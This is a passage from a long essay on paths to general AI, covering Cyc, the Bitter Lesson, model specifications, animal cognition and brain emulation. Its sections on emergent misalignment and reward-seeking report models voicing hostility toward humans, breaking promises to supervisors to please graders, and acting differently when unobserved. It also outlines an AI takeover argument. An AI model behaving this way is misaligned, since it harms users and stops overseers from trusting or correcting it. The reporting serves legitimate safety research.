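Every rule here has exceptions, so the rules strongly support the conclusion but don't prove it. Still, a user can read each step, and an engineer can find and correct the rule behind a mistake, which nobody can do with the weights of a large neural network.

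By 1995, Cyc had about a million entries, which had taken a century of person-time to produce. By 2023, it had tens of millions, and the work had taken 2,000 person-years in total. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the final size at about 30 million entries and the cost at $200 million, or roughly $7 an entry. Hiring more people didn't help much, because larger teams lost coherence and got less done overall.

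Speed was another difficulty, because a logical language that can express whatever people say is very slow to reason in. Cyc's engineers addressed this by adding special-purpose reasoners for jobs such as solving quadratic equations or balancing chemical equations. They had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but then noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

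Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request for patients suitable for a clinical study, and the program would explain its choices. But Cyc never began to teach itself or came close to general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. That could explain why outsiders ignored it, but not why the company's own staff, who had full access, were still checking every entry by hand after four decades.

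Meanwhile, language models learned from ordinary text to work out what "they" means in sentences like the one about the police. The physicist Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, agrees with Lenat that a machine needs an enormous amount of unstated knowledge. Lenat was right about that, but wrong to think that people would have to write the knowledge down.

### Why hand-written knowledge fell behind

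Since the 1960s, Dreyfus had expected symbolic AI to fail. He thought common sense was mostly know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, rather than a store of facts. He and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A beginner at chess follows rules about features such as who controls the centre, while a grandmaster looks at the position and the right move comes to mind. Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the grandmaster must still be following the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

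The history of Cyc supports him. When Cyc was too slow at a practical job, its engineers showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps. The engineers often turned the answer into another special-purpose reasoner. So the experts were not thinking as Cyc did, and the engineers had to correct for the difference one subject at a time.

Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He also welcomed neural networks, because their designers supply examples instead of rules. A neural network still runs as a program on an ordinary computer, so his argument is against writing a mind's rules by hand, not against minds that are programs.

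The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the assumption in symbolic AI that a machine needs an objective description of the world, with one symbol for each thing in it. *Intelligence without Representation* explains that he rejected such descriptions but let his robots use partial models. Partial models suit a robot avoiding furniture, since it can look again at any moment, but they help less with mathematics, where the things to reason about aren't physically present.

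*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) explains the history of AI as a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that engineers should build only the methods for discovering them. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* finds the same pattern in language models, which displaced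 systems built on linguists' rules.

Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had only moved to choosing each network's architecture and preparing its training data. Convolutional networks, then the standard way to label pictures, had a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks called the claim that such systems succeed without human ingenuity "sleight of hand".

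Brooks was right that the ingenuity hadn't gone away, but the finished system contains much less of it than Cyc did. An architecture sets the conditions for learning and leaves out nearly everything the network will learn. Some built-in assumptions have also turned out to be optional. Since 2020, transformers with far less built-in knowledge about images have matched convolutional networks when researchers trained them on enough pictures.

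Defenders of symbolic AI now mostly argue for hybrids. Lenat and Marcus propose that a language model and a system like Cyc could check each other. They would be suspicious of a claim from the model if no logical argument supports it, and of a deduction from the logical system if it hardly ever appears in human writing. Lenat guessed in 1995 that most applications would eventually combine several sources, including neural networks and Cyc, in a passage quoted in *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. Hybrids are now common, though without an encyclopedia of common sense like Cyc's. Language models write and run ordinary programs, and mathematicians use Lean to check the proofs that models produce.

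### Specifying behaviour

Developers who can't specify how a mind works can still write down how they want it to behave. OpenAI did this in its Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and written in plain English. Much of it concerns whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules outrank those of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's rules outrank the user's. If a company sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but not answers, a pupil can't cancel that rule by asking.

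In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and hopes the model will learn to judge new cases well.

Neither document is a program, so it can affect a model only through training. OpenAI described one method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024.

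1. The model receives a request together with the relevant rules. It writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
2. Another model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the best ones.
3. The developers train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall and apply them unprompted.
4. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules supplies the reward.

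Anthropic's original method, from 2022, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then trains it on the improved versions. A model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons provide the reward. For the newer constitution, Claude writes much of the training material, including text that explains the constitution. In both companies' methods, people write the specification and gradient descent finds a mechanism that scores well against it.

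Researchers measure how well a model follows its specification by writing requests that test each rule and having people or other models grade the answers. In 2025 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules. Even with the developers' own models as judges, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, and three judge models agreed only moderately about which answers followed OpenAI's rules. Grading is difficult partly because rules in plain English can conflict or leave a case open, so there may be no fact about whether an answer complied.

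### When training misses the target

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on insecure code had an unintended effect on its answers about other subjects. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When they then asked the model a small set of chosen questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never answered this way.

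The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared, so the flaws alone weren't the cause. The original examples seem to have had their effect because they implied an assistant that harms people who trust it. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on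 invented documents. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained the models on these claims instead of putting them in a prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. In the late version of o3, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. In both conditions, the late version usually did what the grader supposedly rewarded and went against what the leadership supposedly wanted.

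On average across 14 coding tests, the models also shifted towards the grader's preferences, though the size of the shift varied by test. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they suggest a problem with how developers measure adherence to a specification. A model that tailors its behaviour to graders' preferences should do well on a graded test of its specification, and its score won't show how it behaves when no grader is present.

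### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that modern AIs are grown, not crafted, so their makers can't choose their goals. They think this problem will be fatal.

1. Engineers don't write a trained AI's goals. They adjust its weights until its behaviour scores well.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training.
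3. So nobody can predict which goals the AI will end up with. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and their descendants enjoy ice cream.
4. An AI much more capable than people could pursue its goals in ways that never came up in training, and very few goals, pursued that far, leave people alive.
5. Engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower them. The methods then have to work the first time on one that could.

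This is an argument about control. Even if every step is right, growing a general intelligence remains possible, because a machine with goals that nobody chose could still do the whole range of human intellectual work. Højmark and colleagues' results support step 2, at least for versions of one model. The other steps are more controversial.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the comparison with evolution in step 3. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. Barnett and colleagues think bringing up a child is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. This is a good objection to the ice cream example, but fine control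 over the weights doesn't guarantee control over what the training examples teach. Betley and colleagues trained for insecure code and got it, but they also got hostility that they hadn't intended.

Other critics think that training on human text will pass on human values. The AI researcher Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, expects developers to start from some version of human values. He accepts that a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people, but nobody is picking minds at random. Goertzel is building a rival AGI system and doubts that language models alone will produce AGI. Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien motives, such as blackmail, flattery and antisemitism, is typically human.

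Emergent misalignment fits this reply quite well, since the hostile answers read like a film villain's lines. But that is limited comfort, because people wrote the villains' lines too, and a model that inherits human values in general may not have inherited the ones its developers would choose.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk Magazine, points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft an AI by hand. If a crafted AI would be just as deadly, the danger can't come from the fact that today's AIs are grown. Defenders reply that the makers of a crafted AI would have to choose the right goals and make sure they survived as the AI improved itself, and that the makers of a grown AI also have to instil those goals in it. This reply is consistent, but it means that growing an AI worsens an existing problem rather than creating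 it. It also means that, in Yudkowsky's view, a blueprint would not be enough to make an AI safe.

The last reply is that testing can substitute for a blueprint. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Barnett and colleagues argue that cars and planes became safer because engineers kept testing them and fixing problems, and that language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in the same way. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that are too weak to resist correction and AIs that could kill everyone. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think AIs will probably pass through a similar middle stage, when people can still notice and fix problems.

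That seems right for problems that show up in tests. But unlike aspirin, which works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, a model that has learned to satisfy graders may behave differently when it isn't being graded. Developers of such a model need some way to see or control what is going on inside it.

### Getting some of the design back

One approach is to work out the mechanism after training has built it, as Nanda and colleagues did for clock arithmetic. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey tried this on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas, which then led to "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that they had found a real step in the calculation. But their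 method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the requests they tried.

Researchers at OpenAI, led by Miles Wang, used a related method to study emergent misalignment. They found a feature in the model that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also undid most of the damage. This is closer to medicine than to engineering from a blueprint, because the researchers diagnosed and treated a fault in a system they didn't otherwise understand.

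Developers can also influence what training builds. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. A model that cheats on a test is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to cheat in general. Betley's security class had worked in much the same way. Højmark and colleagues regard the technique as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers choose examples and limit which part of the network they can change. Developers can then delete that part, and with it much of what the model learned from those examples. This gives them some control over where an ability forms, but they still don't write the ability themselves.

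### Checking the product

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a three-part approach that doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions will meet the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

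Suppose a neural network controls the valves in a chemical plant. The specification might require the pressure in a tank to stay below a set level. The network would have to supply a proof that each plan met this requirement, and the plant would carry out only the plans whose proofs passed a check. It wouldn't matter how the network found the plans or what its goals were.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out the possibility that a valve sticks, a plan can pass the check and the tank can still burst. Specifications are also easy to get wrong. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement "return the names in alphabetical order", so the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the names that went in. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a requirement such as "do not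 harm anyone".

Mathematics has neither problem. A theorem needs no model of the physical world, and its statement specifies exactly what a proof must establish. Mathematicians could therefore accept Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis once Lean had checked it, although nobody had specified how Claude finds proofs and hardly anyone could yet follow this one. Programmers can likewise ask a model for a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. So a product can meet an exact specification even though its maker has none. Most human work is harder to check this way. A doctor's advice should be good for the patient, but no one has a formal definition of good advice for a verifier to use.

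## What animal minds show about the ingredients of intelligence

Evolution has produced intelligent animals more than once, without a specification to work from. This is convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve in lineages that did not inherit them from a common ancestor. Birds and bats, for example, both fly, but their last common ancestor did not. If several lineages became intelligent separately, the features they all share may be ingredients of intelligence, while the features only some of them have are not required for it.

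The best-studied comparison is between mammals and birds, whose last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Human language and reasoning depend heavily on the neocortex, a folded sheet of six layers of neurons that only mammals have. Because birds lack a neocortex, anatomists for much of the twentieth century concluded that most bird behaviour was reflex.

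### Small brains with many neurons

Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. He means parrots and corvids (such as crows and ravens). *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites a review of 28 areas of cognition that found similar abilities in these birds and primates. Ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans on a standard set of primate tests, except on spatial skills.

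Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues found in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

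In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) looked at where the extra neurons are. They ground pieces of brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, counted them in small samples and scaled up. Ostriches are not known for their intelligence, but their forebrains weigh about three times as much as a crow's. Yet on each side of the brain, the three corvid species studied had more than 300 million neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, while ostriches had about 200 million. This difference was statistically clear only for rooks. The difference was larger in the associative areas, which combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or controlling movement. The corvids had twice as many neurons there as the ostriches.

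Neuron counts don't fully explain intelligence. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. If these birds match chimpanzees in intelligence, they do it with about a sixth as many neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues note that a crow has roughly as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, but they admit the comparison isn't entirely fair, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too. The long-finned pilot whale poses the opposite problem. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, almost twice the human figure.

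Güntürkün and colleagues therefore propose four ingredients of complex cognition:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium;
- an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex, such as keeping track of rules and goals;
- a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, which tells them when an action has succeeded;
- a working memory that holds information in short bursts of activity.

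A large brain and a layered cortex are not on the list. Birds have layers in the areas that process sight, sound and touch, but their equivalent of the prefrontal cortex is an unlayered cluster of neurons. The researchers call the list speculative. It also consists of features that clever birds and mammals share, and both groups are vertebrates that started with the same basic equipment.

### How separately did birds and mammals evolve?

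In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that birds and mammals had inherited their brain circuits from a common ancestor, because the adult circuits look so similar. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved independently, because they grow from different parts of the pallium. Researchers tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in three papers published in *Science* in February 2025.

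These circuits have three groups of neurons. The first receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, the second integrates them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how these groups form in chicks and geckos and compared them with those in mice. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which labeled neurons formed at the time of the injection. In the main sensory region of the chick's brain, the neurons that receive signals form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the integrating neurons form last. In another part of the chick's pallium, which grows from the same embryonic region as the mouse's neocortex, the time when a neuron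 forms doesn't predict its function.

The researchers also measured which genes were active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early, and grouped the cells by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, came almost entirely from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, contained cells from both. So birds and mammals seem to have kept their common ancestor's inhibitory neurons and evolved new circuits with different excitatory ones.

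The other two papers complicate this. For *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues made an atlas of cell types in the chicken pallium and compared it with similar data from mice and reptiles. They too found that most inhibitory neurons were shared and many excitatory ones were not. But neurons in one associative area of the chicken brain resembled those in the deep layers of the mouse cortex, and Bastienne Zaremba says in Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) that these probably have a common origin. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues found the same match by training neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, then comparing these switches across species.

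The case for convergence also depends on Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. Their earlier work gives this some support, since it found that the circuits of the cerebellum, which birds and mammals did inherit, form in the same order in several species. However, Zaremba and colleagues found chicken neurons that start in different parts of the embryo and end up very much alike. If a neuron's starting place doesn't fix what it becomes, different starting places are weaker evidence of separate evolution. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's view.

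Birds and mammals probably inherited many of the same brain components from a common ancestor but evolved much of the circuitry separately. This is enough to show that a vertebrate doesn't need a neocortex to be clever.

### Crows, octopuses and bees

In 2007 Alex Taylor and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether seven wild-caught New Caledonian crows would use one tool to get another. Meat lay in a hole too deep for the short stick provided. A longer stick lay in a barred box, where the crows could reach it only with the short one. A second barred box held a useless stone. Six of the seven crows first tried to get the long stick with the short one, and four got the meat on their first attempt.

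Taylor and colleagues suggested that the crows reasoned by analogy with what they already knew about sticks and food. Joanna Wimpenny and colleagues at Oxford ran similar tests in 2009 and were more cautious. Their crows could use up to three tools in a row, but a crow might do this without a plan, by treating any useful stick as worth getting. In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues placed the parts of the problem out of sight of one another and added a useless tool or apparatus, so the crows had to remember what was where. Several still chose correctly, which is harder to explain without planning.

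The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, rewarding them with food and punishing them with a mild electric shock. Untrained octopuses in the next tank watched a trained one choose four times. The experimenters then offered these observers both balls, without any reward. The observers mostly attacked the ball they had seen attacked, and they learned faster by watching than the others had by training. (Octopuses are colour-blind, so they must have told the balls apart by brightness.) Critics replied that watching an attack may simply draw attention to one ball, which is much less than imitation. Even so, the observers had used another octopus's behaviour to guide their own, although octopuses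 normally live alone.

Bumblebees have at most about a million neurons. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London gave them a box that opened in two steps. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Bees in colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never solved it. To train a few demonstrators, the experimenters had to temporarily reward the first step. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees that foraged beside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step. The bees may not have understood why the blue tab mattered, but the result shows that an animal with a very small brain can learn from others something it didn't discover alone, which many researchers had thought only humans could do.

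### Solving problems without neurons

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and left one thick tube along the shortest route.

Solé and colleagues explain how the slime mould does this. Fluid flows more easily through short, wide tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid grow wider. If two equally wide tubes join the same pieces of food, one 10 centimetres long and the other 20, the short tube carries twice as much. It widens while the other shrinks, which increases the difference until only the short tube is left. The same equations describe electric current in a network of resistors. Solé and colleagues conclude that the slime mould finds the route without any internal computation that represents it. The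 route comes from both simple local growth and the maze, which a person designed.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this cognition. Some think cognition comes in degrees, because single cells already have memory, feedback and adaptation, and a brain only has more of them, better organised. Others reserve the word for systems with particular features, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols, and warn that otherwise anything that responds to its surroundings will qualify. Solé and colleagues would rather compare systems on their maps than argue about the definition. They note that researchers in the emerging field of diverse intelligence treat the question experimentally, by testing where the methods of behavioural science are useful. Which side is right makes little difference for AGI. The slime mould shows that one kind of problem can be solved without neurons, but nobody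 has found an organism without neurons that solves many kinds of unfamiliar problems.

### What the animals have in common

The animals in these experiments differ in nearly every respect that someone might have thought essential.

| | Chimpanzee | Raven | Common octopus | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 7.4 billion in the pallium | 1.2 billion in the pallium | About 500 million, most of them in the arms | Roughly a million or fewer |
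| Layered neocortex | Yes | No | No | No |
| Social life | Groups | Pairs and flocks | Mostly solitary | Colonies |
| Care of young | Years | Months | None after hatching | Workers feed the larvae |
| Usual lifespan | Decades | A decade or more | One to two years | Weeks to months |

An octopus becomes a capable problem solver without parents or teachers, so its entry in the table for care of young is relevant to the claim that a mind needs a childhood. It doesn't refute that claim for human-level intelligence, because Pothos and Widdows find no evidence that any nonhuman animal does science, and only humans have complex written language.

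All of these animals are alive, have bodies, evolved by natural selection and consist of cells. Because they share all four features, comparing them can't show whether intelligence requires any of the four. Similarly, birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and all of them flap. Someone who studied only flying animals in 1850 could have concluded that flight requires flapping, muscles and a metabolism, but aeroplanes fly without any of these.

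Evolution could also work only by modifying organisms that already reproduced, so building in silicon and copying a finished mind into a new body were never options. We should therefore expect to find no non-living minds in nature, whether or not such minds are possible. Solé and colleagues similarly think the empty regions in their maps of cognition mostly show what evolution and engineers have not yet tried.

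By the same reasoning, crows and octopuses cannot show that intelligence is possible without life or a body, since they have both. Evidence for that has to come from systems that lack them, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude. Their successes are better evidence that intelligence does not require life than that it does not require evolution or a body, because both models learned from text written by people who had evolved and had bodies.

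### Observers only see the successes

Some people argue that general intelligence can't be very hard to produce, because blind evolution produced it. In 2012 the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the objection that observers can only evolve on planets where intelligence evolves, so its evolution here may not be evidence of how likely it was.

Suppose there are a million planets like Earth. Observers appear on half of them if intelligence evolves easily, but on only one if it takes extraordinary luck. In both cases, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

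The conclusion depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. They would all see the same thing whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so you learn nothing about which is true. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories with more observers, which shifts the odds towards easy evolution by 500,000 to 1. That would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has the awkward consequence that you could also be almost certain the universe is enormous without any astronomical evidence.

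Any observers will find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, however unlikely that was. They won't necessarily find it in a separate lineage, so crows and octopuses are better evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. The strength of the evidence from birds depends on whether they inherited their circuits. If birds evolved the important ones separately from mammals, that step probably wasn't so unlikely, but if both groups inherited them from a common ancestor, the circuits could have been a fluke. Octopuses are stronger evidence than birds because the ancestor we share with them had a much simpler nervous system. But no other lineage has reached human abilities, so convergent evolution can't show that the last steps were easy.

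Shulman and Bostrom also consider timing, using a model first proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter. In the model, evolution must complete *n* steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they divide the habitable period, on average, into *n* + 1 equal stretches. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion. If that final stretch is typical, then 5.5/(*n* + 1) = 1, and *n* is four or five. Nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago, so perhaps one of these steps fits in the time since. This is a crude estimate from a single planet, but it makes a long series of very improbable steps between the first brains and ours look unlikely.

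Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on which assumption about observers is correct. Even then, the evolutionary argument shows only that intelligence isn't fantastically improbable, not how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search.

### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

Animal researchers have spent more than a century learning not to fool themselves. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. About ten years later, a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans nearly always failed. Hans had been watching for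 small, unconscious movements people made when he reached the right number.

It is just as easy to underestimate an animal's abilities. Psychologists distinguish competence, what an animal can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of dogs, which seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. In the usual test, an experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly because the container distracted them. Other tests suggest that they understand that hidden objects still exist.

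Voudouris and colleagues think AI researchers make both mistakes. Image-recognition networks can be more accurate than people, yet fail on pictures with changes too slight for anyone to see. They fail because they often rely on textures and other superficial patterns, which is a Clever Hans effect. Language models, by contrast, used to be surprisingly bad at adding large numbers, partly because "100" may be a single token while a longer number is split into several uneven ones. The models did much better when researchers changed how the digits were grouped, so the earlier scores had understated their ability.

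The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and tunnels, in which researchers can give a program tests adapted from animal psychology, such as finding food that has rolled out of sight. Its developers ran a competition in 2019 in which entrants didn't see the tests in advance, and the best program passed fewer than half of them. Voudouris, Cheke and others later compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did poorly with tools. The children were clearly better at going around obstacles, working out where food must be by elimination, and remembering hidden objects.

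In 2024 another team from the same network of researchers connected language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the arena. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children outperformed them. Those models are now several generations old, and their successors improved quickly at ARC-AGI-3, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to what current models could do in the arena.

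A fair comparison should also give animal and machine the same experience. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a figure on a screen, and found that the chicks could recognise it from new angles. In 2023 the group built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a chick moving around in it would see, and trained vision transformers on those images alone, without labels. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. On this task they didn't need far more data than a brain, although many researchers had assumed that such networks do.

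### Do brains and networks arrive at the same representations?

If evolution and training independently produce the same internal representations, this would suggest that the problem, rather than the material, determines the solution. The oldest evidence comes from vision. Without being programmed to do so, networks trained to label photographs usually develop detectors for edges at particular angles in their first layer, much like the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats around 1960.

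Later layers resemble the brain more loosely. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that responds to whole objects, and tried to predict their activity from that of artificial networks shown the same pictures. A network trained only to recognise objects predicted about half of the variation that any model could have explained. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' activity.

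In 2023, however, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became still more accurate, they became worse at predicting the same part of the monkey brain. The networks seemed to be recognising objects differently from monkeys. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had already warned that a network can predict how neurons respond without responding to the same features. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so a network that responds to fur may predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline of a cat. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by giving a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, which people identified as a cat but the networks they tested mostly classified as an elephant.

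Research on navigation also shows that a similarity between animal brains and artificial networks can depend on researchers' design choices as well as the task. Rats have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves around. In 2018 two teams reported an apparent case of convergence, in which networks trained to keep track of their position developed similar cells. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track their position, but grid-like cells appeared in only a small minority, after the researchers had made particular choices about how to encode the answer.

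Artificial networks may also be becoming more alike. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, they approach a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by measuring how much two models agree about which items are most similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If each model listed the ten items most similar to a given one, the lists would have one or two items in common, which is well above chance but far from a single shared representation.

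Resemblances between language models and human brains are even harder to interpret. Comparing crows with apes is informative because their intelligence evolved separately. A language model learns from human writing, so if it groups ideas as people do, it may have learned the grouping from them, much as birds and mammals both inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor.

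## How much of the brain's physics a machine must reproduce

Another way to find out which features of a brain matter is to build a copy that leaves some of them out and see which abilities it loses. If thinking depends on quantum states, a copy without them should lose some abilities, and so should a copy made of simple electrical units if thinking depends on the chemistry of living cells.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's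 brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### Levels of detail

| Level | What the copy includes | If this is the simplest level that works |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The wiring explains most of what a brain does |
| Spiking neurons | Cells that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold | The timing of signals matters, but most of what happens inside a cell doesn't |
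| Dendrites | The branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs, and the processing within them | Single cells do much of the computing, so a copy needs more hardware |
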